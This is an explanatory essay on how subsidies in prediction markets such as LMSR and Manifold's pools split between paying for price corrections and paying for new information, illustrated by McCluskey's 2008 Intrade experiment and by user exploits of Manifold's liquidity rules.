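# Designing subsidies and bounties that pay for information rather than exploitable mispricing

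## How a subsidised market pays traders, and for what

A prediction market is a market in contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The simplest contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents is usually read as a chance of about 70%. These prices have a decent record. The Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on US elections, came closer to the result than major opinion polls about three times in four, and internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. The economist Robin Hanson cites both results in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) as grounds for creating markets whose only purpose is to collect information.

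Someone who wants a forecast like this may have to pay for it. A subsidy here is money that a sponsor expects to lose so that other people will reveal what they know. Subsidised markets are one way to spend it. Prize pools for forecasters and bounties for finding software flaws work similarly, in that the sponsor announces a payment rule in advance and pays whoever satisfies it.

A subsidised market can pay traders for two different services. Suppose a sponsor sets an opening price of 50% on an event that any attentive newspaper reader would put at 90%. The first reader to notice buys until the price reaches 90%, and earns money for information that was already in the newspaper. Later, someone who has phoned a supplier or built a model moves the price from 90% to 98%, and she earns money too. The public estimate is the probability a competent person would give from freely available information,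 here 90%. The correction payment is the money for moving the price from the opening price to the public estimate, and the information payment is the money for moving it further with new knowledge. For the best-studied kind of subsidised market, a few lines of algebra separate the two payments exactly.

### Why the sponsor has to pay

Markets for information tend not to start on their own. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they don't, nobody will bet against her, and her knowledge stays private. More generally, the no-trade theorems of economics show that rational, risk-neutral people who start from the same beliefs won't bet against each other at all if one person's winnings can only come from another's losses, because any offer to trade hints that the person offering knows something. Chen and Pennock (2007) also point out in *A Utility Framework for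 Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that posting an order in a thin market, where few people are around to trade, gives away information with little chance of a benefit in return.

Ordinary financial markets avoid this problem because some people, whom economists call noise traders, trade for reasons unconnected with information, and informed traders profit at their expense. A sponsor can deliberately take the noise traders' place by funding an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, trades by a fixed formula, and loses money on average. Traders as a group can then make a profit, and even a lone trader has a reason to reveal what she knows.

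The biggest exchanges now mostly do without a subsidised market maker. Polymarket and Kalshi run order books, in which traders post their own bids and offers. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched, and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) interprets such histories as a division of labour, in which the subsidised market maker is useful while counterparties are scarce and becomes unnecessary once enough traders arrive. But the two venues may not attract the same people. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, model an order book and a subsidised market maker operating on the same event. People who post quotes in the book lose money whenever news overtakes a quote, so in equilibrium they keep their quotes outside the range that news could move the price into. Informed traders then find no profitable quotes in the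 book and trade with the subsidised market maker instead. This result is theoretical, and the paper's trading data come only from Polymarket, with no automated market maker for comparison. Still, it suggests why a sponsor who cares about the forecast rather than trading volume might want to pay for a subsidised market maker.

### From scoring rule to market maker

Statisticians had scoring rules for buying a forecast from one person long before anyone ran these markets. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability she reported and what then happened. Under a proper scoring rule, she expects to earn most by reporting her true belief. Some rules lack this property. If a rule pays $100 times the probability she gave to the actual outcome, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely does best by reporting 100%, which earns her an expected $70, compared with $58 for reporting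 70%.

The logarithmic rule is proper. It pays a constant plus b × ln(r), where r is the probability she gave to whatever actually happened and b is a dollar amount that the sponsor picks. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects, apart from the constant,

b × [p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)]

and a little calculus puts the maximum at r = p.

This works for one forecaster, but a sponsor who asks ten people gets ten different numbers, has to pay ten times, and has no agreed way to merge the numbers. Hanson's solution was to have the ten share a single rule in sequence. The market always displays a current probability, and anyone may change it if she pays the amount due under the rule for the old probability and receives the amount due for the new one. A trader who moves the price from r to r′ earns b ln(r′) − b ln(r) if the event happens and b ln(1 − r′) − b ln(1 − r) if it doesn't.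 She can influence only the new probability, so if she trades once, her best move is still to set it to what she believes.

With this arrangement, the sponsor's total payment for a given outcome depends only on the opening and final prices, however many people trade in between. Suppose b = $100 and the market opens at 0.5. One trader moves the price to 0.7, a second lowers it to 0.6, a third raises it to 0.9, and then the event happens. The first earns $33.65, the second loses $15.42 and the third earns $40.55. The total is $58.78, the same as a single trader would have earned by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step.

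The sponsor's loss is also capped at b ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the opening price of the outcome that occurs, because the final price can't exceed 1. With n outcomes that all open at the same price, the cap is b ln n. For a yes-or-no question opened at 0.5 with b = $100, the sponsor can lose at most $69.31. Unequal opening prices raise the maximum loss, because the outcome that occurs may be one that opened low. If "yes" opens at 0.9 and "no" occurs, the sponsor can lose up to $230.26.

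Nobody needs to see the logarithms to trade. Chen and Pennock show that the same mechanism can run as a shop that sells shares, each of which pays $1 if its outcome occurs. Let q₁ to qₙ be the numbers of shares sold so far. The program keeps track of a cost function,

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

and charges each buyer the difference between C after her purchase and C before it. The price of outcome i is the slope of C as qᵢ increases, which works out as e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of all such terms. Prices therefore always add up to 1. This is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR.

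The earlier trade gives the same result when made through the shop. To push a fresh market from 0.5 to 0.9 with b = $100, a trader buys about 219.72 "yes" shares for $160.94. If the event happens, she receives $219.72, a profit of $58.78. If it doesn't, she loses the $160.94. The value b, usually called the liquidity parameter, sets how much money it takes to move the price. With b = $1,000, the same push would take ten times as many shares and ten times as much money, and the sponsor's maximum loss would be ten times higher.

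### Splitting the bill in two

How much should the sponsor expect to pay? Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, give the basic formula. A trader who believes r′ and moves the price there from r expects to earn

b × D(r′‖r), where D(r′‖r) = Σ r′ ln(r′/r), summed over the outcomes.

D is the relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so a trader expects to profit whenever her beliefs differ from the market price.

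Now let p₀ be the opening price, p the public estimate, and S a signal about the outcome X: a phone call, a dataset, a calculation. Somebody who sees S ends up with a new belief, p_S. If all of the signal reaches the price, the market ends at p_S, and for that signal the expected subsidy is b × D(p_S‖p₀). The trick is to route the trip through the public estimate by writing

ln(p_S/p₀) = ln(p_S/p) + ln(p/p₀)

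and then to average over all the signals that might have turned up. The first term gives the average distance from the public estimate to the informed belief. This is the definition of the mutual information between S and X, the average amount by which learning the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome. In the second term, ln(p/p₀) doesn't depend on the signal at all. The beliefs p_S must average out to p, or the public estimate would be wrong in a predictable direction. So the second term comes to the relative entropy of p from p₀, and

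expected subsidy = b × D(p‖p₀) + b × I(S; X).

The first part is the correction payment and the second is the information payment.

The ingredients appear in earlier work. In one of their proofs, Chen and colleagues split a trade into two "virtual" steps this way, the first moving the price from a careless value to the best value that the available evidence supports. They also use the fact that the opening price and the distribution of signals determine the traders' combined expected profit. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, prove the second half on its own, showing that a trader who adds her signal to a market that already reflects everything known before her earns, on average, the mutual information between her signal and the outcome, given what came before. Their market has no correction payment because its opening price matches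 the traders' shared initial belief.

In effect, b is the price of information. The sponsor pays b dollars for each natural unit of information (nat), or about 0.69b dollars for each bit, the amount one learns from the toss of a fair coin. With b = $100, a signal that settled a true fifty-fifty question would earn $69.31, and one that only nudged the odds would earn a few dollars or less. The price is the same for every trader, whatever it cost her to get the information.

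The formula also explains the advice in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) that a sponsor should open the market at her own beliefs to minimise her expected payment. That payment then can't exceed b times the entropy, or uncertainty, of those beliefs. Opening at other prices adds b times the relative entropy between her beliefs and those prices. Following the advice and choosing b both involve other trade-offs.

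### A market on a likely event

In the opening example, b = $100, the market opens at 0.5 and the public estimate is 0.9. A trader can do research that has a five-in-six chance of confirming the common view, which raises her belief to 0.98, and a one-in-six chance of finding a serious problem, which lowers it to 0.5. The probability-weighted average of these beliefs is 0.9, as it must be if she starts from the public estimate.

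| Trade | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't | Expected profit, given the trader's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the price, 0.5 to 0.9 | +$58.78 | −$160.94 | $36.81 |
| Research confirms, 0.9 to 0.98 | +$8.52 | −$160.94 | $5.13 |
| Research finds a problem, 0.9 to 0.5 | −$58.78 | +$160.94 | $51.08 |

The correction payment is $36.81. The information payment is five-sixths of $5.13 plus one-sixth of $51.08, which is $12.79. The sponsor therefore expects to spend $49.59, and about 74% of that goes to the correction, which gives the sponsor no new information.

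Most of the information payment comes from the rarer result. A trader who confirms what everybody already thinks earns very little under this rule, and one who finds out that everybody is wrong earns ten times as much, which seems right for a sponsor who wants to hear bad news. The correction payment rises steeply with the error in the opening price. The first trader would have expected only $2.01 if the public estimate had been 0.6, and $63.71 if it had been 0.99. Small errors therefore cost the sponsor little, while large ones use up most of the budget.

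Better research could improve the ratio only up to a point. If traders between them found out the answer for certain, the expected bill would be the full $69.31, and $36.81 of that, more than half, would still go to whoever noticed and corrected the bad opening price.

Suppose the research costs $50. At b = $100, nobody will do it for an expected $12.79. For the information payment to cover the cost, b has to rise to about $391. But b multiplies both payments, so the correction payment also rises, to about $144. The sponsor now expects to spend $194 to buy $50 worth of work, with a worst case of $271. The bigger subsidy makes the research worthwhile, but 74% of the expected spending still goes to the correction payment.

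In practice, $391 is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that traders care only about their average profit. When the research confirms the public view, the trader at b = $391 must risk about $629 for a chance to win $33, and she gets no money back until the event is decided. Most people would want a higher average profit to accept that risk and delay.

### How sharp is the line?

The public estimate is harder to observe than to define, because even "freely available" information takes time to gather. If working out the 90% took an hour with court filings and three polls, then $36.81 is roughly an hour's pay for a useful service, and a sponsor who had no idea where to open the market may be glad to have bought it. If it took only a glance at another website, the trader was paid for almost no work.

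Grossman and Stiglitz made the general version of this point about financial markets in 1980. If gathering information costs anything, prices can't already reflect all of it, because then nobody would get paid for gathering it. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked information in prediction markets, uses their argument to conclude that some mispricing has to persist and that informed traders profit from it. The argument supports paying something for corrections, but it doesn't justify $37 for a fact that takes a minute to find. A fair test is whether the sponsor would have paid someone that much to look it up.

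The correction payment mostly rewards speed. Chen, Reeves and colleagues note in a footnote to *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* that when every trader has the same information, the market becomes a race to profit from it first. Several people may see that 0.5 is wrong and be willing to correct it for a few dollars each, but the formula pays the entire $36.81 to the first one who does.

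An informed trader who arrives first collects both payments, an expected $49.59 in the example. She could skip the research, move the price to 0.9 and still collect $36.81, so the research adds only $12.79. A subsidy with b at about $101 would therefore not be enough to fund the $50 of research, even though it would bring her total to about $50. If anything, the correction payment discourages research, because someone else may take it while she is on the phone to the supplier.

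Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, summarises a study by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information that traders held. If subsidised markets behave the same way, the sponsor pays almost in full for correcting prices to match public information, but gets only part of what traders know privately. Corrections aren't automatic, though. Galanis also cites a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi in which random shocks to prices in 817 markets were still visible 60 days later.

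Only a few people seem to earn the information payment. In *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, Bossaerts and colleagues (2022) used trading data alone to identify the traders who had moved prices in an informative direction. Everyone else's trades, as a group, looked like noise. Galanis reports that a later version of this work, on markets that ran the LMSR, found that informed traders were a small minority, that only they earned the profits the LMSR should give an informed trader, and that markets with them forecast better. This is roughly what a sponsor would hope for, and it means that her money has to reach a handful of people.

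It also matters whether traders can combine what they know, because the formula's second term assumes that all of S ends up in the price. Galanis tested this with language models trading in LMSR markets, three to a market, each with private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question. In theory, the price should reach the right answer in all four of his set-ups. The median market gave the right answer a probability of nearly 100% in the two easiest, 73% in the third, and 50% in the hardest, a version of a logic puzzle in which players must reason about what others know about what they know. When he repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest, where they tended to hedge near 0.5. If a market opens and closes at 0.5, the sponsor loses no money but learns nothing, even though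 the traders had the whole answer between them.

### When it pays to push the price the wrong way

So far each trader has moved the price to what she believes, which is her best strategy if she trades only once. If she can trade again later, she may do better by misleading the others first, depending on how the traders' signals relate to one another.

Chen and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, the answer already exists and each trader has a separate clue to it. For example, a batch of products is made from either good or bad materials, and each customer knows only whether her own unit broke in the first month. Once the quality of the batch is known, one customer's experience gives no further information about another's, so the clues are conditionally independent. Honest trading at the first opportunity is then the only equilibrium, because the clues overlap and a trader who waits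 finds that others have already been paid for part of what she knew.

In the second case the signals are independent but together determine the outcome, as votes do in an election. Given the outcome, they are no longer independent. If a candidate needed both of two votes to win and lost, learning that one voter chose him tells you that the other didn't. Signals like these are worth more after the others have been revealed. Kong and Schoenebeck call the first kind substitutes and the second complements, and use an information-theoretic argument to show that a trader who can hide her signal but not lie about it should reveal substitutes as early as possible and complements as late as possible.

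A trader can also profit by misleading other traders. Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the market asks whether both landed heads. It opens at the correct public estimate of 0.25, so there is no correction payment to earn. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Suppose Bob assumes her first trade is honest. If Alice has tails, she knows the answer is no, but she moves the price up to 0.5, as though she had heads. If Bob has heads, he concludes both coins are heads and pushes the price to 1. Alice then drives it to 0 and collects an unlimited sum, which Bob has to pay.

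Bob would soon stop trusting Alice's first move. Chen and colleagues solve a restricted version of the game in which that move must be either honest or "heads". With fair coins, she plays honestly two-thirds of the time and claims heads the other third, whatever she has. Bob knows this and discounts her claim, so when he has heads himself he moves the price to 0.75 instead of 1. As a result, in one game out of twelve the price is 0.75 for an outcome that Alice knows is false.

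With b = $100, the sponsor's expected bill is $56.23 however Alice and Bob play, because Alice's last trade always takes the price to the truth. Honest play would give Alice $21.58 and Bob $34.66, but with the bluffing she gets $28.77 and he gets $27.47. Alice gains at Bob's expense by creating a mispricing and then being paid to correct it. This is harmless if the sponsor only uses the closing price, but it's a defect if the sponsor wants to act on the forecast before the market closes. The defect is worse in a market with no fixed last round, where no equilibrium reveals all the information after any finite number of trades if the signals are independent.

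Dependence between signals doesn't always lead to this. In one example in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, Bob sees the same coin as Alice with probability one half and otherwise sees nothing, and Alice does best to trade honestly at once. The good behaviour of conditionally independent signals is specific to the logarithmic rule. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) contains a counterexample for the quadratic rule, the other common proper scoring rule, in which neither of two such signals can shift a strong prior belief by itself.

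As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose a discounted LMSR, in which the same price move earns less the later it comes, so waiting to correct one's own bluff costs money. They prove that under discounting the price converges exponentially to the full-information value, even when the signals are independent and the market has no last round.

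## Peter McCluskey's subsidised election markets on Intrade, 2008

In 2008 Peter McCluskey, a stock trader who blogs about prediction markets, tried to find out what difference the US presidential election would make. He used his own money to pay for an automated market maker on six contracts about what would happen after the election. They traded on Intrade, an Irish exchange where people bet real money on politics. Intrade's main contracts, on who would win, didn't need a subsidy. Zumbrun (2008), in *Can Intrade Win After The Election?*, reported trading volume of more than a million each for Barack Obama and John McCain.

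Four of the contracts came in two pairs, each with one contract for a Democratic win and one for any other result. The first pair was about how much the federal debt would grow in the year to 30 September 2011, and the second about how many US troops would be in Iraq on 30 June 2010. Intrade quoted prices from 0 to 100 points, at ten cents a point. If a Democrat won, the Democratic debt contract would settle at 0 for no increase, at 100 for an increase of $1 trillion or more, and in proportion in between. If a Democrat did not win, it would settle at 0. The last two contracts were bets that oil futures and Treasury bond futures, respectively, would move in the same direction on election day as the Democrat's price on Intrade.

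### The rules

McCluskey set out the terms in *Automated Market Maker for certain Intrade contracts* (2008). On each of the four debt and troop contracts, his program opened with a bid of 48.80 and an ask of 51.20, for 115 contracts either way. Both quotes moved up one step on a fixed list of prices after a trader bought all 115, and down one step after a trader sold it 115. The program could lose at most $7,906.25 on each of these contracts. On the oil and bond contracts it traded 38 at a time and could lose at most $5,193.84 each, so he was risking about $42,000 in all. Intrade agreed to charge no trading or expiry fees.

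The algorithm comes from the mathematical appendix to Hanson's *Idea Futures*, an article in the magazine *Extropy*. With the formula Hanson suggests for the steps, it is a stepwise version of the LMSR. A cap of $7,906.25 then corresponds to a liquidity parameter b of about $11,400.

The subsidy did produce trading. A July post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Intrade’s Conditional Prediction Markets* (2008), compared McCluskey's contracts with an unsubsidised set about the next president's effect on growth, unemployment and crime. Those had huge gaps between bid and ask, or no offers at all, and apparently had never traded. The post called McCluskey's experiment a spectacular success. McCluskey replied that he couldn't agree yet, because one of his contracts had a price that made no sense. (He also pointed out that a few of the unsubsidised contracts had traded. He had traded one himself.)

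### How the money leaked

The price of a conditional contract combines two forecasts. The Democratic debt contract is worth the chance that a Democrat wins multiplied by the expected debt figure if one does. Dividing the contract's price by the election price gives the debt forecast, which is called the implied price.

Suppose a Democrat has a 62.5% chance of winning, and everybody expects the debt to rise by $800 billion, or 80 points, if that happens. The contract is worth 0.625 × 80 = 50, the program's opening price. Then the Democrat does well in a debate and the chance rises to 70%. Nobody has learned anything about the debt, but the contract is now worth 56. The program doesn't use prices from the election market, so it is still selling at 51.20.

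A trader buys 115 contracts at 51.20 and another 115 at the next step, 53.70. She stops there because the following step, about 56.2, is above the contract's expected value of 56. If she then sells 184 contracts on a Democratic victory at 70, she makes $81.65 whoever wins, provided the debt figure is 80 as everyone expects. She can work out these trades from the election price and the expected debt figure alone.

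The sponsor loses more over the whole life of the contract. As in any LMSR, campaign swings that reverse add nothing to the total loss, but the election result is permanent. In this example, a Democratic win moves the price from 50 to 80 and costs the sponsor about $2,200, while a defeat moves it to 0 and costs $7,906. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the sponsor pays about $4,340 to have the election result copied from one Intrade market into another.

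Suppose an analyst's research can reveal whether the debt figure under a Democrat will be 70 or 90, with both equally likely beforehand. The same formula pays about $370 for this research if the Democrat wins and nothing if he loses, or $230 on average. So around 95% of the expected subsidy goes to people relaying the election news. In the terms of the previous section, the public estimate moves whenever the odds move, and a market maker that doesn't follow it pays for a new correction each time.

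McCluskey knew about part of this in advance. He said in July that he would lose nearly $8,000 on the contracts that expired at zero when the election was settled.

The opening prices also gave money away. The two debt contracts cover every election result, so together they are worth the expected debt figure, which can't be above 100. Opening both at 50 was therefore right only if everyone was certain of a $1 trillion increase. The troop contracts had the same problem, with a ceiling of 200,000 troops. One reader guessed that the opening prices gave away more than $1,000, and the formula gives about $1,300 if the July prices were fair.

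### What the prices were worth

The senseless price was the program's bid for the non-Democratic debt contract. On 28 July it offered 34.4, while a bet on a non-Democratic victory cost 33.3, even though the debt contract could never pay more than the victory bet. Anyone could sell the debt contract, buy the victory bet and be sure of at least 1.1 points, or $12.65 on a full order. If Intrade required margin for the worst case on each side separately, the trade would have tied up about $1,137 until the election or later, which may be why nobody had traded enough to remove the mispricing.

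McCluskey published his evaluation, *Automated Market Maker Results* (2008), a week after the election. The implied price of the non-Democratic debt contract had been above 100, the highest possible payout, about 48% of the time, and that of the non-Democratic troop contract about 22% of the time. The two Democratic contracts stayed below 100, partly because their prices were nearer 50, where correcting them took less money. He also compared the implied prices with the price of a Democratic victory. He expected correlations closer to 0 than to 1, because most election news has little to do with troops or debt, but over most time intervals they were above 0.6, and often above 0.8. The financial crisis should have raised the debt forecast under either party, but this didn't appear in the prices. He concluded that the four contracts had given voters no valuable information.

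The blogger Mike Linksvayer, in *Archive for November, 2008* (2008), had been more positive just before the vote, noting that the contracts consistently pointed to a smaller debt increase and fewer troops under a Democrat. But stale quotes would produce the same pattern. If a debate raises a Democrat's chance from 62.5% to 70% and the debt contract stays at 50, its implied price drops from 80 to 71, as if the debate had cut the expected debt increase by $86 billion. Meanwhile, a non-Democratic contract stuck at 30 goes from an implied 80 to 100. Linksvayer noticed that the pattern reversed briefly in early September, when McCain surged after the Republican convention, and he attributed the reversal to the contracts being slow to respond. I'd expect a real forecast about Iraq to be steadier, so McCluskey's reading seems better.

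The unsubsidised contracts were also mispriced in the same week, and for a while their prices implied a greater than 100% chance of strong growth under McCain. Slow prices therefore weren't peculiar to McCluskey's program, but his program was paying for them.

Pushing prices to the right level took a lot of money, and McCluskey wondered whether his subsidy had made it too expensive. Suppose McCain's chance falls from 30% to 10%, roughly the figure Zumbrun found the day before the election, and everyone is sure the debt will hit the $1 trillion ceiling. Traders would have to put up about $12,500 to move the non-Democratic contract from 30 to 10, for an expected profit of about $1,300.

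A software bug provided an accidental test of lower liquidity. *Automated Market Maker Problems* (McCluskey, 2008) describes how, in late October, a trader exploited the program's handling of partly filled orders and used up its credit. McCluskey cut the order size from 115 contracts to one, then restored about half of the liquidity on 1 November (*Automated Market Maker Changes*, 2008). In the week between, prices were more volatile but hardly more efficient. This is weak evidence, because the same correction would have needed only $109, but the expected profit would have been about $12.

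The oil contract did better. From May its price implied that the election would have some effect on oil prices. The implied effect was strongest in September, when the race looked close and traders expected an Obama win to push oil down. McCluskey thought voters should have taken that seriously, though he wouldn't put much confidence in a single contract. The outcome was unclear because oil rose over the period the contract measured, mostly on Tuesday morning before there was much news of the result, and then fell while the result was becoming certain. He wished he had started the measurement period on Tuesday instead of at Monday's close. The bond contract never showed any expected effect.

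One likely reason for the oil contract's advantage is that its price didn't reflect the election odds. The contract's payout depended only on whether two prices moved together, so 50 was a sensible opening price. The price could stay there through any number of debates without anyone earning money by correcting it.

### Following the election price

A commenter named Jason, replying to McCluskey's evaluation, suggested that the program adjust its quotes as the presidential market moved. It would keep a quote for the implied price, say 80, and multiply it by the current election price before posting it. Traders would then have to disagree with the implied price to make money. He also suggested starting with little money at risk and tightening the quotes once trading had shown roughly what the implied price should be.

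McCluskey said he should have thought of the first idea, although it might make his possible losses hard to work out. He was less sure about the second, because traders might look at a thin market early on, decide it wasn't worth their attention and never come back. In *An Improved Automated Market Maker* (2010), he similarly worried that a market that starts thin offers little to the first traders, who may have to do the most research.

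His worry about losses was justified. The cap holds because the price depends only on the program's holdings. Once the quotes also follow an outside price, a trader who can move that price can buy from the program, push the outside price up, sell back at the higher quote, and repeat. In *On Market Maker Functions*, Hanson (2009) gives a related warning that when liquidity changes, a trader can move the price a long way cheaply while the market is thin, then profit by moving it back once the market is deep.

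Intrade's election price was also an imperfect guide. In October 2008, Rothschild and Wolfers (2008) argued in *Market Manipulation Muddies Election Outlook* that manipulation was distorting it, and Intrade's chief executive, Delaney (2008), promised to monitor the accounts responsible in any future case. Some mispricing remained four years later. *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets* records an afternoon in October 2012 when Mitt Romney's chance stood at about 30% on Intrade and under 20% on Betfair, another exchange.

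A more modest link would have avoided most of this. If the program had refused to pay more for the non-Democratic debt contract than the price of a non-Democratic victory, it would not have held up impossible prices. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012) develop a general version of this approach in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*. Their market maker prices related contracts separately, looks for logical contradictions between the prices, and makes the correcting trades itself, which recovers some of its losses. They tested it on more than 300,000 probability estimates from a survey about the 2008 election and found that it also combined information better than unlinked markets. They argue that computers are good at keeping prices consistent, so traders should be paid for the information they bring.

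### The case for an obvious target

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as TheZvi, argued in 2018 for something close to McCluskey's original design. He said a sponsor who stands in for the noise traders should publicise this and use a simple, obviously beatable program with known rules. A smarter program costs less and may quote better prices, but traders can't easily tell whether it is worth trading against. "Thin markets want obviously dumb providers," he writes, and the sponsor can switch to a smarter program as the market matures.

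Traders could certainly beat McCluskey's program, but hardly any seem to have known that. One reader of his evaluation had looked at the contracts online and couldn't tell that they were subsidised. Another, who had traded two of them and thought he accounted for about a third of the total volume, said the main problem was how few traders knew about or understood the contracts and the subsidy. So the experiment isn't a fair test of whether a beatable program attracts many traders when it is well advertised.

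The experiment is better evidence about what the crowd would do. The same trader said he had little reason to work out what the implied price should be, because he could consistently sell the two non-Democratic contracts at or above the price of a Republican victory, with no fees. He usually wouldn't push them more than a point or two below McCain's price. He also kept cash free for the main election market, where he could profit quickly when a large investor's trades occasionally moved prices several points out of line. He was the most active participant anyone identified, and the subsidy had paid him for comparing prices on the same website.

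More publicity would probably have brought in competitors who got rid of the impossible prices sooner. But they would have been competing for the same easy profits, most of which would still have gone to whoever followed the election fastest. Mowshowitz's advice works if the program is naive about what the sponsor wants to learn. McCluskey wanted to learn about debt and troops, but traders could profit most from his program's failure to follow the election.

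## Manifold: user-created markets and the rules that changed after they were exploited

McCluskey had to write software and make a deal with an exchange to subsidise six contracts. On Manifold, a prediction-market website founded in 2021, anyone can subsidise a market by typing in a question and paying a fee. The fee is in mana (M), a play money that users can buy but can't turn back into cash. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, give two reasons people still want it. Until 2024 users could donate mana to charity at M100 to the dollar, and Manifold also ranks traders by monthly profit. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut the donation rate to a tenth, donations to one popular fund rose more than a hundredfold in the following week. About 10,000 people were active on the site in late 2023, and some of them found ingenious ways to collect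 subsidies without forecasting anything.

### A pool of YES and NO shares

A creator who puts up M100 fills the market's pool with 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares, as Manifold explains in an early note on market creation. A YES share pays M1 if the event happens and a NO share pays M1 if it doesn't, so a pair is always worth M1.

Manifold's market maker uses a different formula from the LMSR. In the simplest version, it keeps the product of its YES and NO share counts constant, here at 100 × 100 = 10,000. The price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares.

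Suppose a trader thinks the chance is 90% and spends M200. The program turns her M200 into 200 YES and 200 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now holds 300 of each. It then gives her YES shares until the product of the two share counts is back at 10,000. That leaves 33.33 YES and 300 NO in the pool, so she gets 266.67 YES shares and the price is 300/333.33, or 90%. She gains M66.67 if the event happens and loses M200 if it doesn't. If 90% is right, her expected profit is M40 before fees.

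The creator gets back whatever is left when the market resolves, M33.33 for YES or M300 for NO. She can lose at most her fee, and she should expect to lose some of it. Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?* notes that the more correct the market is at the end, the less she gets back.

The subsidy here can also be split into payments for correction and payments for information. If the price P is right, an M100 pool has an expected value of 200 × √(P(1 − P)), which is M100 at 50%, M60 at 90% and about M20 at 99%. In the first section's example, where the public estimate is 90%, correcting the opening price of 50% costs the creator M40, and the research earns M20. Two-thirds of the expected subsidy therefore goes to the trader who moves the price to the public estimate, compared with 74% under the LMSR.

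### Opening at the right price

Manifold's original mechanism treated the creator's money as a bet at a probability she chose. Manifold stopped using it for yes-or-no markets in March 2022, after a user, Kevin Zielnicki, criticised it in a blog post. Another user, Pepe, developed the replacement formula. Manifold awarded each of them M10,000, according to *Bounties*, its list of user rewards.

The simple product formula is awkward for any opening price except 50%. To open at 33%, the pool needs twice as many YES shares as NO shares. A creator with M100 can put in 100 YES and only 50 NO, which leaves 50 NO shares with nothing to do. Pepe's version instead keeps

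YES^p × NO^(1 − p)

constant, and the price becomes p × NO / (p × NO + (1 − p) × YES). When the pool holds equal numbers of YES and NO, the price is simply p. The creator can therefore put all 100 pairs to work at any opening price. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the weights in markets created after 15 March 2022 were the probabilities the creators chose.

In the 90% example, opening the market at 90% eliminates the M40 correction payment. The weighted pool pays less for the same research, about M12, but the creator could bring that back to M20 by putting in about M170. Her total expected loss would then be M20 instead of M60.

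For some reason this option went away. When McCluskey (2024) reviewed the site in *Manifold Markets*, every market seemed to open at 50%. One of his examples was a market on whether medicine would master head transplants within ten years. It was trading at 7%, and he wondered why it had ever been higher. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes a market on whether a major statement about AI would come out within ten days. Traders with no special evidence quickly bid it down from 50% to 10%. On an M100 pool, that move has an expected profit of M40 if 10% fairly reflects the public evidence. The statement did come out, so these traders lost. The only person buying YES on the first day worked on AI, but other traders didn't assume that this buyer had inside information.

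A creator can collect the correction payment herself if she trades first. *Keep giving market creators more tools*, a July 2025 post on the site, complains about having to do this. A creator who thinks the chance is 71% must open at 50% and then buy until the price reaches 71%, which ties up another M56 for an M100 pool. She expects to win about M9, all of it her own money. Manifold replied that it might let creators choose an opening price between 10% and 90%, but that they might not bother, since they can trade the difference for a profit. The answer was "I don't care one lick about profit, I want to predict the future!"

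### Why multiple-choice markets waste added money

When someone adds mana to an existing yes-or-no market, Manifold recalculates p so that the price doesn't change and the pool can use every share. In the multiple-choice markets it introduced in 2023, Manifold instead fixed p at 0.5. A user called Eliza (2025) calculated the resulting loss in *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares*.

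The problem is easiest to see when the options are independent. Suppose one option trades at 80% and receives M100 of a new subsidy, which makes 100 YES and 100 NO shares. At 80%, the product formula needs four NO shares for every YES share, so the pool takes 100 NO and 25 YES. Manifold throws away the other 75 YES shares, which are worth M60. At 99%, it would throw away M98 of the M100.

When the options' probabilities must add up to 100%, the arithmetic is more complicated but the result is similar. In Eliza's example, three options stand at 80%, 10% and 10%, and somebody adds M1,000 to the pool, but its value rises by only M377. The other M623 was in YES shares of the leading option, which nobody gets.

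This hurts creators who sensibly wait for the price to settle before adding most of their money, so that they don't pay for the early correction. One commenter had been adding money this way to markets on American football injuries, and learned from the post why he kept losing mana.

### Subsidise, bet, withdraw

Users could once withdraw their subsidies. Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* describes how people abused this to improve the profit graphs on their profiles. They subsidised a market, placed their bet, and then withdrew the subsidy.

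Suppose a market with an M100 pool stands at 50% and everyone knows the chance is 90%. A trader can expect to make M40 by correcting the price. If she first adds M900 of her own, the pool is ten times as deep and the same correction earns her an expected M400. But M360 of that comes out of her own subsidy, so her net gain is still M40. The trick makes sense if the graph counted the winning bet and ignored the loss on the subsidy, because people on the site compete for rank. Withdrawing the rest of her M900 kept other traders from winning it.

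On 14 June 2022 Manifold gave the user Isaac King M10,000 for privately reporting an exploit that involved withdrawing liquidity. Manifold called it an "infinite money glitch" and said it had fixed the problem. Users could still withdraw liquidity for a while, judging by the *Guide to Market Types*, which still described withdrawal and seems to be one of the help pages that Manifold (2022) rewrote on 22 June. In October Manifold rewarded three more users for finding another exploit in the market maker's liquidity.

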